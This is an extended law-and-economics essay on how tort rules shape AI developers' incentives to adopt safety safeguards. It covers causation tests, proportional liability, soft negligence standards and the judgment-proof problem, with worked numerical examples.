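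Causation looks easy in the fence example because a witness might have seen how high the ball was. In his 2013 chapter, Grady gives an example where the evidence is almost as good. A driver going 45 miles an hour through a school zone hits a child. If the car left a 90-foot skid mark, a court can infer that a slower car would have stopped in time. But if the child jumped out from behind a bush directly in front of the car, driving at the speed limit would not have helped, and the speeding driver will usually not be liable.

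When an AI developer fails to run tests, there may be no evidence of whether those tests would have prevented a particular injury. A court would have to know which faults the tests would have found, how the developer would have fixed them, and what the corrected model would then have told the user. Chat logs can't establish that last point because they record only what the actual model wrote.

*Causation and Incentives in Updating Courts* (Miller, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about whether an untaken precaution would have prevented an injury. In the first, the answer depends on a fact that a court could try to find out. For example, a drug might work only in patients with a certain gene. In the second, no such fact exists, and all anyone can know is the probability that the precaution would have worked. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so uncertainty about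 what a better-tested model would have told a particular user may often be of the second kind.

Suppose the injuries from the developer's models all look alike, and each plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. In the original example, the safeguard would have prevented $20 million of the $45 million in injuries, or 44 percent. Each plaintiff can show only a 44 percent chance that the safeguard would have prevented their injury, so they all lose. The developer pays nothing and would skip even a safeguard costing $1 million.

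If the safeguard cuts ordinary harm from $30 million to $10 million, it prevents 67 percent of that harm. Every plaintiff now wins, including the one-third whose injuries would have happened anyway, so the developer pays the full $30 million. That is more than it would owe if a court could identify the preventable injuries, but still less than the safeguard costs.

Under this test, plaintiffs win only if the preventable injuries are more than half of the total, so the developer always pays less than twice the harm it could have prevented. If the preventable harm is $20 million, it pays less than $40 million whatever the other figures are. Better evidence might let courts sort the injuries into groups with different odds, but the same limit would apply to each group and therefore to the total. If courts apply the test strictly, it can remove the developer's whole incentive to take the safeguard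 but can never make that incentive strong enough.

Courts sometimes relax the requirement. In his 1983 article, Grady cites a Louisiana case from 1885, *Reynolds v. Texas & Pacific Railway*, in which the court accepted less proof because the railway's negligence had greatly multiplied the chances of an accident. A federal appeals court took a similar approach in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which Miller quotes. Under that approach, if an act was negligent because it made a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happened, a jury may infer causation, and the negligent party must bring evidence against that inference. A developer without such evidence might then pay all $45 million, as under full liability.

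The developer could respond to this presumption by arguing that skipping the safeguard was negligent only because of the risk of catastrophe, and that an injured user did not suffer that type of accident. It might also use this argument against liability as a whole.

A plaintiff might do better by showing that the omission was deliberate. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, people who cause harm intentionally or recklessly are liable for a broader range of harms than those who are merely negligent. Grady's economic explanation is that much ordinary negligence consists of lapses that would be too expensive to eliminate, and heavy liability for them could discourage useful activities. Neither reason applies to deliberately leaving out a cheap and effective precaution. He cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case in which the court relaxed the requirement to prove causation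 because the defendant had deliberately omitted many highly productive precautions.

A developer that skips a safeguard because paying the claims would be cheaper has done so deliberately. It is less clear that a court would call the decision reckless, because the safeguard is expensive, at $40 million a year, and the developer would say it made a reasonable business judgment. Internal documents comparing the two costs would presumably hurt its case. The Raine family's change of theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct could therefore affect what they have to prove about causation as well as the size of the damages.

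Plaintiffs can also choose which missing precaution to complain about. Grady notes that they may offer several in the same case, each with its own question of causation. The Raines list five. It is much easier to argue that a hard stop would have ended a particular conversation about suicide than that longer testing would have changed it. Lawyers will rely on the precautions they can connect to the injury, which tend to be specific to one kind of harm. Broad measures such as longer testing might also prevent a catastrophe, but they are harder to connect to any one victim. I expect this to weaken deterrence most for the precautions where the deterrence gap is already widest.

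### Paying in proportion to the probability

A court could avoid the abrupt change in liability at 50 percent by awarding each victim a share of the damages equal to the probability that the defendant caused the injury. *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983 working paper, published as an article in 1985) shows why this gives better incentives.

In one of his examples, each accident costs 1,000. Background causes create a 30 percent chance of an accident, and a careless injurer adds 3 percentage points. Care would cost 18 and reduce the injurer's contribution to 1 percentage point. Due care requires it because it saves 20 in expected harm. Half of the accidents the injurer causes can't be told apart from most of the background ones. The chance that the injurer caused any one of these doubtful accidents is only about 7 percent, so the injurer never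 pays for them. The accidents that are clearly the injurer's create an expected liability of 15, which is less than the cost of care, so the injurer does not take care.

Under proportional liability he also pays 7 percent of the damages in every doubtful case, including the many accidents he did not cause. This adds 15 to his expected liability, bringing it to 30. That equals the harm he causes, so he takes care.

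Shavell asks whether the harm came from the injurer's activity or from something else, such as whether a chemical plant or ordinary medical X-rays caused a cancer. Applying his idea to a missing safeguard extends it to a different question, whether the harm would have happened without the developer's carelessness. Under this extension, each victim in the original example receives 44 percent of the damages, for a total of $20 million. If ordinary harm falls from $30 million to $10 million, each victim receives 67 percent and the total is still $20 million.

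The following table compares what a developer pays in a year for skipping the $40 million safeguard, assuming that every victim sues:

| Rule | Ordinary harm of $45 million, or $25 million with the safeguard | Ordinary harm of $30 million, or $10 million with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $45 million | $30 million |
| Incremental liability, with perfect proof | $20 million | $20 million |
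| More likely than not, if injuries look alike | $0 | $30 million |
| Proportional liability for the missing safeguard | $20 million | $20 million |

Only the $45 million in the first row is enough to make the developer buy the safeguard. Proportional liability solves the problem of proving causation. This is worthwhile because it would restore the incentive to take any safeguard costing less than $20 million. It cannot make up for the missing $50 million, because the developer pays only what it would have owed if causation had been clear.

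Shavell does not recommend the proportional approach for torts in general, since he suspects that real uncertainty about causation is rare in most of them. He finds it appealing where such uncertainty is common, as with many environmental and health risks. Even there it would be expensive, partly because more people would sue, since a victim with a 20 percent chance of being right would have a claim worth something. More cases would probably go to trial, and the trials would cost more, because the parties would argue about the exact probability instead of whether it passes 50 percent.

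Another argument for the usual test is that it produces smaller errors. Ben-Shahar describes a calculation by the legal scholar David Kaye. If the harm is $100 and there is a 40 percent chance that the defendant caused it, awarding nothing produces an expected error of $40. Awarding $40 produces an expected error of $48, because the amount is wrong whether or not the defendant was responsible. Shavell replies that people care mainly about the consequences of an error, such as whether a company goes on exposing them to a carcinogen. He also thinks it is less unfair to make large firms pay for harm they probably did not cause than to make individuals do so. I find that persuasive for AI companies, at least if a court has already found them negligent.

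American courts have used a similar approach before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), victims of the drug DES could not identify which manufacturer made the pills that harmed them, so the court made each company pay according to its market share. That solved a different problem, because the drug was known to be the cause.

Porat and the legal scholar Alex Stein have suggested placing liability on whoever created the uncertainty or was best able to prevent it. This approach would fit cases where an AI developer failed to keep records of its tests or preserve old versions of a model. It might also give developers a reason to produce the evidence that plaintiffs now lack.

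### Judging care before or after the event

The analysis so far has assumed that the court knows how likely each kind of harm was before the accident. The legal economist Keith Hylton, in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, argues that causation has more complicated effects than the earlier economists thought, because courts often judge precautions after the accident, when some of the uncertainty is gone.

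*Negligence, causation, and incentives for care* (Hylton and Lin, 2013) deals with precautions that reduce the chance of an accident only if some uncertain event intervenes. For example, suppose a filter against a certain kind of misuse costs 3 and would prevent a loss of 20, but only if someone attempts that misuse, which has a one-in-ten chance. Before anyone attempts it, the filter saves 2 on average, so it is not worth buying. After the misuse has caused the loss, a court may compare the cost of 3 with the loss of 20 and find the developer negligent for not having the filter.

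Hindsight can also favour the defendant. If the chance of misuse had been one in two, the filter would have been worth 10 and skipping it would have been negligent. But if the injury then happened in some other way, which the filter could not have stopped, a court looking back might conclude that the filter was useless and the developer was careful enough.

According to Hylton, the usual but-for test works as Shavell described when a court can reconstruct what care was worthwhile before the accident. If the court can do this with some error, Grady's analysis of uncertain standards applies. If it can hardly do this at all, the test can distort incentives, generally towards too much care, and proportional liability might be better. Hylton (2015), *Information and Causation in Tort Law*, proposes explicitly including the probability of the intervening event in Hand's formula.

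For catastrophic risk, however, I think hindsight would mostly lead developers to take less care. When an injured user sues, nobody has used the model to make a weapon, so a court that judges the safeguard by what happened will count only the ordinary harm and find no negligence. The developer has a legal duty to take the safeguard only if the court judges the decision as it stood before the event, when the expected catastrophic harm was $50 million.

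Scholars dispute how likely courts are to do so. In *Causation and Incentives with Updating Courts*, Hylton and Zhou (2020) assume that the law requires courts to give substantial weight to the facts of the accident when estimating how likely the intervening event was, though courts may also give some weight to their own prior estimates. Miller replies that the cases allow a simpler reading, in which courts judge fault by the risks before the accident and causation by what happened afterwards.

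One of Miller's examples is *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad* (1920). A jury had found a barge owner negligent for not carrying a lifebuoy. The appeals court did not question that finding but denied liability because nobody on board knew how to use a lifebuoy properly, so having one would probably not have helped. Miller also points out that in *Carroll Towing* Hand used the probability of the accident before it happened, since afterwards the probability was 1.

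Miller's reading seems doctrinally right, and it supports counting the catastrophe. But a jury learns about the risks and the injury in the same trial, and requiring it to ignore what it knows when deciding fault may have little effect.

### Would the injury have happened without the model?

Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, suggests changing the causal requirement itself. He observes that it can be difficult or impossible to show that an accident would not have happened if a driver had kept to a reasonable speed, but it is usually much easier to show that it would not have happened if the driver had not been driving. He proposes that the easier showing should be enough to hold a negligent driver liable.

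Shavell's model has three possible states of the world. In the safe state no harm occurs, in the risky state harm occurs unless the party takes care, and in the dangerous state harm occurs regardless of care. Under the existing test, incremental liability, a negligent party pays only for harm in the risky state. Shavell proposes replacing it with full liability, under which a negligent party also pays for harm in the dangerous state. His argument for the change is mainly about enforcement.

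If courts catch every negligent party, Shavell's test and the existing one both induce due care, as the early economists thought. The tests differ if negligent parties pay only some of the time. Let q be the probability that a party who ought to pay damages does. Under the existing test, the party takes care only if q is greater than the cost of care divided by the expected harm that care would prevent. Shavell's test lowers this threshold to the cost of care divided by all the expected harm from the activity.

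Under the existing test, the developer with the $15 million safeguard adopts it only if it expects to pay more than 75 percent of what it owes (15 divided by 20). Under Shavell's test, it adopts the safeguard if it expects to pay more than 33 percent (15 divided by 45). Unreported injuries and failed lawsuits would then have to spare the developer more than two-thirds of what it owes before it could save money by being careless.

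The benefit is smaller for the $40 million safeguard. No level of enforcement can induce the developer to take it under the existing test, because even perfect enforcement yields only $20 million. Shavell's test can, but only if enforcement is above 89 percent, the level that full liability needs. His formal results assume that care costs less than the harm a negligent party would have to pay for, which is not true of a safeguard inside the deterrence gap.

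A court using Shavell's test would ask whether the injury would have happened if the developer had not released the model. The plaintiff would still have to prove negligence, for instance by showing that the tests were too short, but would not have to prove what longer tests would have changed. This would remove much of the difficulty with broad precautions like testing and make lawyers more willing to rely on them.

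The new question would also be hard to answer if other companies offer similar models. A developer could argue that someone who used its chatbot to plan a cyberattack would otherwise have used a competitor's or found the same information online. Whether a plaintiff wins might also depend on how the court defines the activity, which could be offering chatbots at all, releasing one particular version, or adding a feature such as long-term memory.

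In *Raine*, the parents would need to prove that their son would not have died if OpenAI had not made ChatGPT available, instead of proving that a hard stop or better testing would have saved him. This change would narrow the dispute about causation, but OpenAI's claim that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT would still be relevant.

Shavell also considers whether people take part in risky activities too often. Negligence law encourages this under either test, because a party that takes due care pays nothing for the harm it still causes. Leaving catastrophe aside, a developer that spends $15 million on due care will release its models if they are worth more than $15 million to it. If the models still cause $25 million of ordinary harm, releasing them benefits society overall only if their value exceeds $40 million. If enforcement is imperfect, Shavell's test reduces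 the problem somewhat, because some parties who would be careless under the existing test take care under his.

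## Can a stricter standard of care produce less care?

So far the developer has faced a yes-or-no choice about one safeguard. A real company also decides how much to spend, and one that won't spend everything the law requires may still spend part of it. Let x be the developer's yearly spending on safety, in millions of dollars. Suppose that expected ordinary harm is 100/x and expected catastrophic harm is 2,400/x, also in millions of dollars a year, so that doubling the spending halves both. At x = 10, for example, expected ordinary harm is $10 million a year and expected catastrophic harm is $240 million.

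If ordinary harm were the only concern, the best level of spending would minimize x + 100/x. A sum of the form x + k/x is smallest when x is the square root of k, so ordinary harm alone justifies spending 10. Both harms together come to 2,500/x, which justifies spending 50. Up to that point, each extra million spent prevents more than a million of harm, so a court that applies Hand's formula and counts the whole catastrophe will set the standard at 50.

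Suppose the court also imposes full liability, so that a negligent developer pays for all the ordinary harm. Meeting the standard costs the developer 50. Ignoring it costs only 20, because the developer can minimise x + 100/x by spending 10 and paying claims of 10. The developer therefore ignores the standard.

The developer makes the same comparison for any standard above 10. Complying costs the amount the standard requires, and ignoring the standard always costs 20. The developer therefore complies with any standard up to 20 (assuming it complies when the costs are equal) and spends only 10 on care if the court requires more.

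| Standard | Share of the catastrophic harm that the court counts | Developer spends | Claims paid | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 | 0 | 260 |
| 15 | About 5 percent | 15 | 0 | 182 |
| 20 | One-eighth | 20 | 0 | 145 |
| 30 | One-third | 10 | 10 | 260 |
| 50 | All | 10 | 10 | 260 |

The last column adds the developer's spending to both kinds of expected harm. It leaves out claims, which only move money from the developer to its users. The total would be 100 if the developer spent 50, but no standard in the table leads it to do so. A court that counts the entire catastrophe gets no more care than one that ignores it, while a court that counts an eighth of it gets twice as much.

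The highest standard that the developer will obey depends on the ordinary claims, not on the size of the catastrophe. If expected catastrophic harm were a hundred times larger, the right level of spending would rise from 50 to 490, but the developer would still ignore any standard above 20. With ordinary harm of k/x, a developer that ignores the standard spends the square root of k, and the highest standard it will obey is twice that. (The factor of two comes from this formula, and other relationships between spending and harm would give a different one.) If the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the ordinary harm, because most victims never sue, it spends 5 when it ignores the standard and obeys no standard above 10.

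### Incremental liability removes the effect

Call the standard z, and let it be anything above 10. Under incremental liability, a developer that spends less than z pays only for the preventable ordinary harm, 100/x − 100/z, so its total cost is

x + 100/x − 100/z

The court fixes the last term, and the developer's spending has no effect on it. The developer therefore minimises x + 100/x, as before, and spends 10. This costs it 20 − 100/z, while compliance costs z. The difference between the two is

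z − (20 − 100/z) = (z − 10)²/z

which is positive for every z above 10. The developer stays at 10 however high the standard is.

The developer spends 10 on care whether the standard is 20 or 50, but it pays claims of 5 under the lower standard and 8 under the higher one. Raising or lowering the standard between these levels changes how much money injured users receive without making anyone safer. The stricter standard reduces care only under full liability, where falling even slightly short makes the developer liable for everything.

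Economists originally saw the insensitivity of incremental liability as an advantage. In *Legal Error*, Schwartz (1998) returns to Kahan's fence and supposes that every court mistakenly requires 11 feet when the right height is 10. The owner will still build 10 feet, because the eleventh foot costs more than the claims it would avoid. Incremental liability thus protects people from courts that set the standard too high. But a developer that pays only for ordinary harm has the same reason to ignore a correct standard of 50.

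### Lenient standards for injurers with limited assets

Economists have found the same ceiling for injurers whose assets are worth less than the harm an accident would do. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, work out the highest standard of care that such an injurer would rather meet than ignore. They recommend that courts require that level or the socially best level, whichever is lower. This rule gets the most care possible out of the injurer. The *Journal of Legal Studies* published the result as Ganuza and Gómez (2008), *Realistic Standards*.

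In their worked example, reducing the probability of an accident to p costs the injurer −ln p, which rises without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose the accident would do damage of 100 and the injurer owns 10. The best policy for society is to reduce the probability to 1 percent, which costs 4.6. If courts set that as the standard, the injurer will ignore it and reduce the probability only to 10 percent, at a total cost of 3.3 in care and expected liability. But the injurer will obey a standard of 3.7 percent, since meeting it also costs 3.3. Accidents are therefore a little over a third as likely under the more lenient standard as under the strict one.

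Ganuza and Gomez explain this by pointing out that negligence law implicitly subsidizes injurers who take due care, because victims bear the losses that remain. An injurer who finds the standard too expensive to meet gets no benefit from this subsidy, so lowering the standard can give that injurer a reason to comply.

An AI developer that can pay every ordinary claim is not poor in this sense, but it has the same incentive as a poor injurer, because both compare the cost of care with damages smaller than the harm. In Ganuza and Gomez's example, the efficient standard works once the injurer's assets exceed about 37 percent of the harm. For the developer, under full liability, it works once claims cover 25 percent of the harm. Claims actually cover 4 percent (100 out of 2,500), so they would have to be more than six times as large before the developer obeyed a standard of 50.

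Dari-Mattiacci (2004), in *Soft Negligence And Cause In Fact*, objected that Ganuza and Gomez had left out causation. He found that when courts consider it, a lenient standard still increases care if care makes accidents less severe, but not if care makes them less likely. The second result matches the proof above, because an injurer who pays only for preventable accidents has no sudden jump in liability to avoid. The first probably depends on the injurer running out of money. If the preventable damage alone exceeds what the injurer owns, the injurer's assets cap the payment, and the injurer gains by meeting a standard that costs less than that payment. This effect would not help with a developer that pays its ordinary claims in full.

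Regulators face a similar choice. Jones (1989) reports in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* that W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser had advised agencies with too few enforcement resources to choose less stringent standards in most circumstances. Their model used a lump-sum penalty for any violation, and Jones showed that the advice depends on the form of the penalty. A lump sum resembles full liability because even a small violation is expensive, which gives firms a strong reason to comply with any standard they can afford to meet.

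A court may also have to apply one standard to companies that differ. Suppose a second developer has the same catastrophic risk but causes only a quarter as much ordinary harm, 25/x. It obeys standards up to 10 and drops to 5 if the standard is higher. Under a common standard of 20, the first developer's level of care is 20 and the second's is 5, for a total cost to society of 635. Under a common standard of 10, both take care of 10 and the total cost is 512.5. The developer that causes less ordinary harm thus limits how high a standard the court can usefully set for both. Ganuza and Gomez reach a related conclusion about assets, finding that the best general standard depends on how wealth is distributed among injurers as well as on their average wealth.

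Tying the standard of care to a company's assets also gives the company a reason to hold fewer assets. Ganuza and Gomez conceded in the original paper that their rule does not work when injurers can manipulate their assets, for instance by outsourcing risky work or underfunding a subsidiary. They thought it best suited to everyday activities such as cycling and gardening. In *Soft Negligence Standards and the Strategic Choice of Firm Size* (2011), they were more optimistic about companies. They found that when firms choose their own size, lower standards encourage them to be larger, and soft standards still do better than traditional ones.

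### When the developer cannot predict the standard

The ceiling of 20 assumes that the developer knows what the court will require. Grady's dam owner has to guess, and builds the dam too high under full liability. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty also gives injurers a reason to take less care, because they might escape liability.

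Calfee and Craswell found that injurers may take too much or too little care even when courts are equally likely to ask for too much or too little. Too little care is most likely when proper care nearly eliminates the risk, because avoiding liability is then worth very little. The developer is in this situation at the efficient standard. At x = 50, only $2 million of ordinary harm remains, so a developer already taking that much care would gain at most $2 million by ensuring that no jury finds it negligent.

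Under full liability, the developer's expected cost is x plus 100/x times the probability that it is found negligent. The table shows how much the developer spends if every standard within a given range is equally likely.

| Possible standards | Average | Spending if the average were certain | Spending when the standard is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 18 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 18 to 22 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
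| 10 to 30 | 20 | 20 | 12.2 |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 10 | 10.6 |

In the first row, uncertainty increases care. The developer can rule out liability by spending 18, which costs less than falling back to 10 and paying claims. In the second row, ruling out liability would cost 22, so the developer gives up on doing so. In the third, it spends a little more than 10 in the hope of a lenient jury. The wide range in the last row helps slightly, because it includes a small chance of a low standard that the developer can afford to meet.

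Schwartz thinks injurers will generally take too much care rather than too little, unless courts' views vary a great deal. That conclusion assumes that damages equal the harm. When damages leave out most of the harm, much less uncertainty can remove the incentive, as the second row shows. Schwartz also warns that there is hardly any evidence about how often courts make such errors or how injurers respond to them.

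A stricter standard can reduce care here too. If the range of possible standards rises from 10–30 to 12–32, the developer cuts its spending from 12.2 to 10, because trying to satisfy even the most lenient juries is no longer worth the expense. Calfee and Craswell found in their own model that, under full liability, tightening a standard can make compliance worse if a small shift sharply reduces the chance that a little more care will avoid liability.

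For AI, the biggest uncertainty may be whether a court will count the catastrophic harm. Suppose there is an even chance that it counts all of that harm and sets the standard at 50, or counts none of it and sets the standard at 10. If the developer spends 10, it has a one-in-two chance of paying claims of 10, for an expected total of 15. It would have to spend 50 to improve its chances, so it spends only 10. The possibility that a court will count the catastrophic harm therefore leads to no additional safety.

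Calfee and Craswell found that under incremental liability, uncertainty can only reduce care, as it does for Grady's dam owner. If half of all juries would accept any amount of testing as reasonable, the developer's spending falls from 10 to about 7.

### What a judge could do

A judge who wanted to use this result would first have to know that a negligent developer will pay for all the ordinary harm, because a softer standard achieves nothing if the developer will pay only for the preventable part. The judge would then estimate what the developer would spend on safety and claims if it ignored the catastrophe, and set a standard that costs no more than that total. Erring on the low side would be much safer. A standard of 18 produces a total cost to society of 157, against 145 at the ceiling, while at a standard of 22 the developer returns to care of 10 and the cost goes back up to 260.

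Courts cannot control the standard this precisely. If jury verdicts might fall anywhere within 10 of the average, no average standard will get the developer to spend more than about 12.5. The result is probably more useful to a legislature or agency that can write a specific requirement and enforce it through damages. Either would still need figures on ordinary harm that perhaps only developers have.

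Leniency would also cost injured users money. If the developer ignores a standard of 50, it causes $10 million of ordinary harm and pays for all of it. If it obeys a standard of 20, fewer users are hurt and the harm falls to $5 million, but the injured users bear that loss themselves. The developer's total cost is $20 million either way. Most of the benefit goes to the possible victims of a catastrophe, whose expected harm falls from $240 million to $120 million. A judge might find it hard to give an injured plaintiff that reason for rejecting the claim.

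A more basic objection is that the standard of care also defines what people owe to one another, whatever damages a court later awards. Porat anticipates this argument from theorists of corrective justice, who see tort law as repairing wrongs between an injurer and a victim. He rejects it as a defence of paying poor victims less, because he thinks corrective justice also requires the standard and the damages to match. But it is a strong argument against lowering the standard for a developer merely because the developer pays too little in damages. A court that called 20 reasonable when 50 was justified would be telling the company that it owed its possible victims less care than it did.

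That message could affect behaviour as well. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020), participants could spend money to prevent an accident that would hurt another participant. After an accident, the person responsible paid the same 270 points whether the money went to the victim or to a charity, but people spent about 25 percent more on prevention when it went to the victim. This shows that care can depend on more than the size of the payment. The experiment provides little direct evidence about companies facing a negligence rule, however, because the participants were individuals, with an average age of 23, who had to pay whether or not they had been careful.

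If some developers would obey the law even when ignoring it is cheaper, a softer standard makes those developers less careful. Each one that reduces its care from 50 to 20 raises the cost to society by 45, from 100 to 145. Each developer that obeys only when obeying is cheaper increases its care from 10 to 20, which lowers the cost to society by 115. On these figures, softening the standard does more harm than good if more than about 72 percent of developers would have obeyed the strict one.

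## Does the threat of the developer's own ruin close the gap?

The calculations so far assume that a catastrophe costs the developer nothing. Although victims could never collect $500 billion, they could still take whatever the developer owns, and that risk gives the developer some reason to be careful.

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay a judgment because the damages exceed its assets and insurance. *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983) gave an early economic analysis of such defendants, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) brought in liability insurance. Shavell points out that an injurer who owns $30,000 will treat liability of $100,000 exactly as he would treat liability of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage,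 because the utility cannot lose more than $100 million.

This adds one term to the deterrence gap. Let A be the value of the developer's assets, and let Δp be the amount by which a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs more than A. A developer that skips the precaution under incremental liability now expects to lose Δo in ordinary claims and Δp × A through ruin, so the gap is

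Δo + Δp × A < B < Δo + Δc

The $40 million safeguard lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, so every $10 billion of the developer's assets adds $1 million a year to the expected cost of skipping it. For a developer with $5 billion, the threat of ruin adds only $500,000 to the $20 million of ordinary claims, so the developer still skips the safeguard. Buying it becomes cheaper only for a developer with more than $200 billion in assets.

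The size of the catastrophe affects only the upper limit, since a company can lose its assets only once. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, and the safeguard lowers its chance by only 1 in 100,000. It still prevents $50 million of expected catastrophic harm, so due care still requires it. But the developer would now need $2 trillion in assets before the threat of ruin made the safeguard worth buying. The threat of ruin can therefore be a serious deterrent when a catastrophe is fairly likely, but it is a weak one when the catastrophe is rare and enormous.

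### Negligence and strict liability near insolvency

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Shavell found that a shortage of assets weakens incentives less under negligence, because an injurer that takes due care owes nothing, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. In his model, strictly liable injurers take more care the more assets they have. Injurers under a negligence rule do the same when their assets are low, but they switch to full due care once their assets pass a certain level, which is less than the harm.

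Ramakrishnan applies this argument to AI. In one of his examples, a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either catastrophe, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the developer would then keep its assets.

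He argues that even a modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability is a significant incentive when so much is at stake. That is right for a company worth nearly a trillion dollars. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, raising the chance of escaping liability by ten percentage points is worth almost $1 billion to the company.

He also thinks a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence. A general counsel can tell the company's leaders that following best practices for testing and safeguards offers some protection against insolvency. Under strict liability, the general counsel can't make that argument, and businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risks, make more of the decisions.

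### A calculation on Ramakrishnan's figures

Ramakrishnan gives a second example with enough detail to test. A developer has assets of $5 billion and faces a 2 percent risk of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety regimes:

- a basic one for $10 million, which cuts the risk to 1 percent
- an advanced one for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5 percent
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1 percent

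He concludes that negligence liability gives developers a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, but he doesn't calculate whether the incentive is large enough. The table shows that calculation, using his numbers. The calculation treats each price as the total cost of a regime, leaves out ordinary harm, and assumes that courts make no mistakes and that victims collect everything the developer owns. Each entry is the developer's spending on safety plus its expected loss of assets, in millions of dollars.

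| Rule | No regime | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100 | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic |
| Full liability, advanced regime required | 100 | 60 | 50 | 200 | Advanced |
| Full liability, comprehensive regime required | 100 | 60 | 75 | 200 | Basic |
| Incremental liability, advanced regime required | 75 | 35 | 50 | 200 | Basic |
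| Incremental liability, comprehensive regime required | 95 | 55 | 70 | 200 | Basic |

Due care requires the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But no rule in the table leads the developer to buy it. With the basic regime, the developer faces a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion, which brings its total expected cost to $60 million, so it will not spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime.

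Negligence does better than strict liability only in the second row, where the court requires less than due care and a negligent developer pays for every catastrophe. The court would have to set a lower standard than the Hand formula requires, as it would when ordinary claims are the only threat.

The second row also depends on how courts treat causation. A developer that buys the basic regime instead of the advanced one doubles the risk, from 0.5 percent to 1 percent, so if a catastrophe occurs, the chance that due care would have prevented it is exactly one half. If victims must show that causation is more likely than not, they lose, and the developer's cost falls from $60 million to $10 million.

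Ramakrishnan may have meant each price to be added to the one before, since he says the advanced regime "further reduces" the risk. The advanced regime would then cost $60 million in total. Under full liability, the developer would pay the same $60 million whether it obeyed a standard set at that level or stopped at the basic regime, so it would have no clear reason to obey. The comprehensive regime would cost $260 million, and the developer would be even less likely to adopt it.

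The economic literature is also divided on whether negligence works better here. In Shavell's model, care is an effort that leaves the injurer's wealth unchanged. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) found that if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. Money spent on care is no longer available to victims, so the injurer has slightly less to lose. But the developer in the example still has $4.99 billion of its $5 billion to lose after buying the basic regime, and its choice is the same in every row.

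### Richer developers

The results change considerably when the developer has more to lose. The next table shows which regime the developer chooses at different levels of assets, again treating the prices as totals.

| Assets | Strict liability | Full liability, advanced regime required | Full liability, comprehensive regime required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $20 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
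| $35 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
| $40 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

Under full liability, the developer obeys the efficient standard once its assets reach $30 billion, or 15 percent of the harm. Under strict liability, it takes the same care once its assets exceed $37.5 billion. If courts set the standard correctly, negligence with full liability therefore has an advantage over strict liability only for developers with assets between those two figures. Incremental liability has no advantage because it has the same threshold as strict liability.

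A soft standard that requires the advanced regime helps most when the developer has between $4 billion and $8 billion. In that range, the developer would comply with the standard, but under strict liability it would buy only the basic regime. Above $37.5 billion, the same standard does harm, because it allows the developer to stop at the advanced regime when strict liability would have led it to buy the comprehensive one.

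So Ramakrishnan's argument is correct in principle, but on his figures it applies to a fairly narrow range of companies. Judges would also need to know whether a developer was in that range to choose the better standard.

### Would a negligent developer really have to pay?

The tables assume that a negligent developer always loses its assets after a catastrophe and a careful one never does. But Ramakrishnan notes that the incentive depends on how far the developer can expect the court's view of reasonable care to track the reductions in risk.

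Under full liability, a court is supposed to require the $5 billion developer to use the advanced regime. If a jury would certainly find the basic regime negligent, the advanced regime is worth buying only if it gives the developer at least a 60 percent chance of being cleared. The incentive is weaker if the jury might also clear a developer that used the basic regime. If the chance of that is above 20 percent, the developer will not pay for the advanced regime, even if it would guarantee being cleared.

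Juries may not be that discerning after $200 billion of damage. Hindsight is likely to make any regime that failed look inadequate, and if jurors would blame the developer whatever it had done, negligence gives it the same incentives as strict liability. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let juries infer negligence, or make the developer disprove it, when a model malfunctions badly. He says the developer would still have some "meaningful (albeit small)" chance of escaping liability. A small chance is worth a lot of money to the trillion-dollar company, but for the $5 billion company, a 10 percent chance of escaping liability with the advanced regime is worth only $2.5 million, which is less than the $40 million the regime costs over the basic one.

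Victims would also have to identify the developer. If someone uses an open-source model in a cyberattack, Ramakrishnan notes, it will often be difficult to show which model it was, whereas a company that provides access through its own servers can keep logs. The difficulty of tracing open-source models gives a developer a reason to choose that riskier form of release, although under negligence the choice might count against it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should distinguish injurers who are never caught from those who are caught but cannot pay. An AI developer could be both, which would compound the problem. If f is the probability that victims can make a negligent developer pay, the threat of ruin is worth f × Δp × A. For the $40 million safeguard to be worthwhile, the developer needed assets of $200 billion when f was 1,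 and it needs $400 billion when f is one half.

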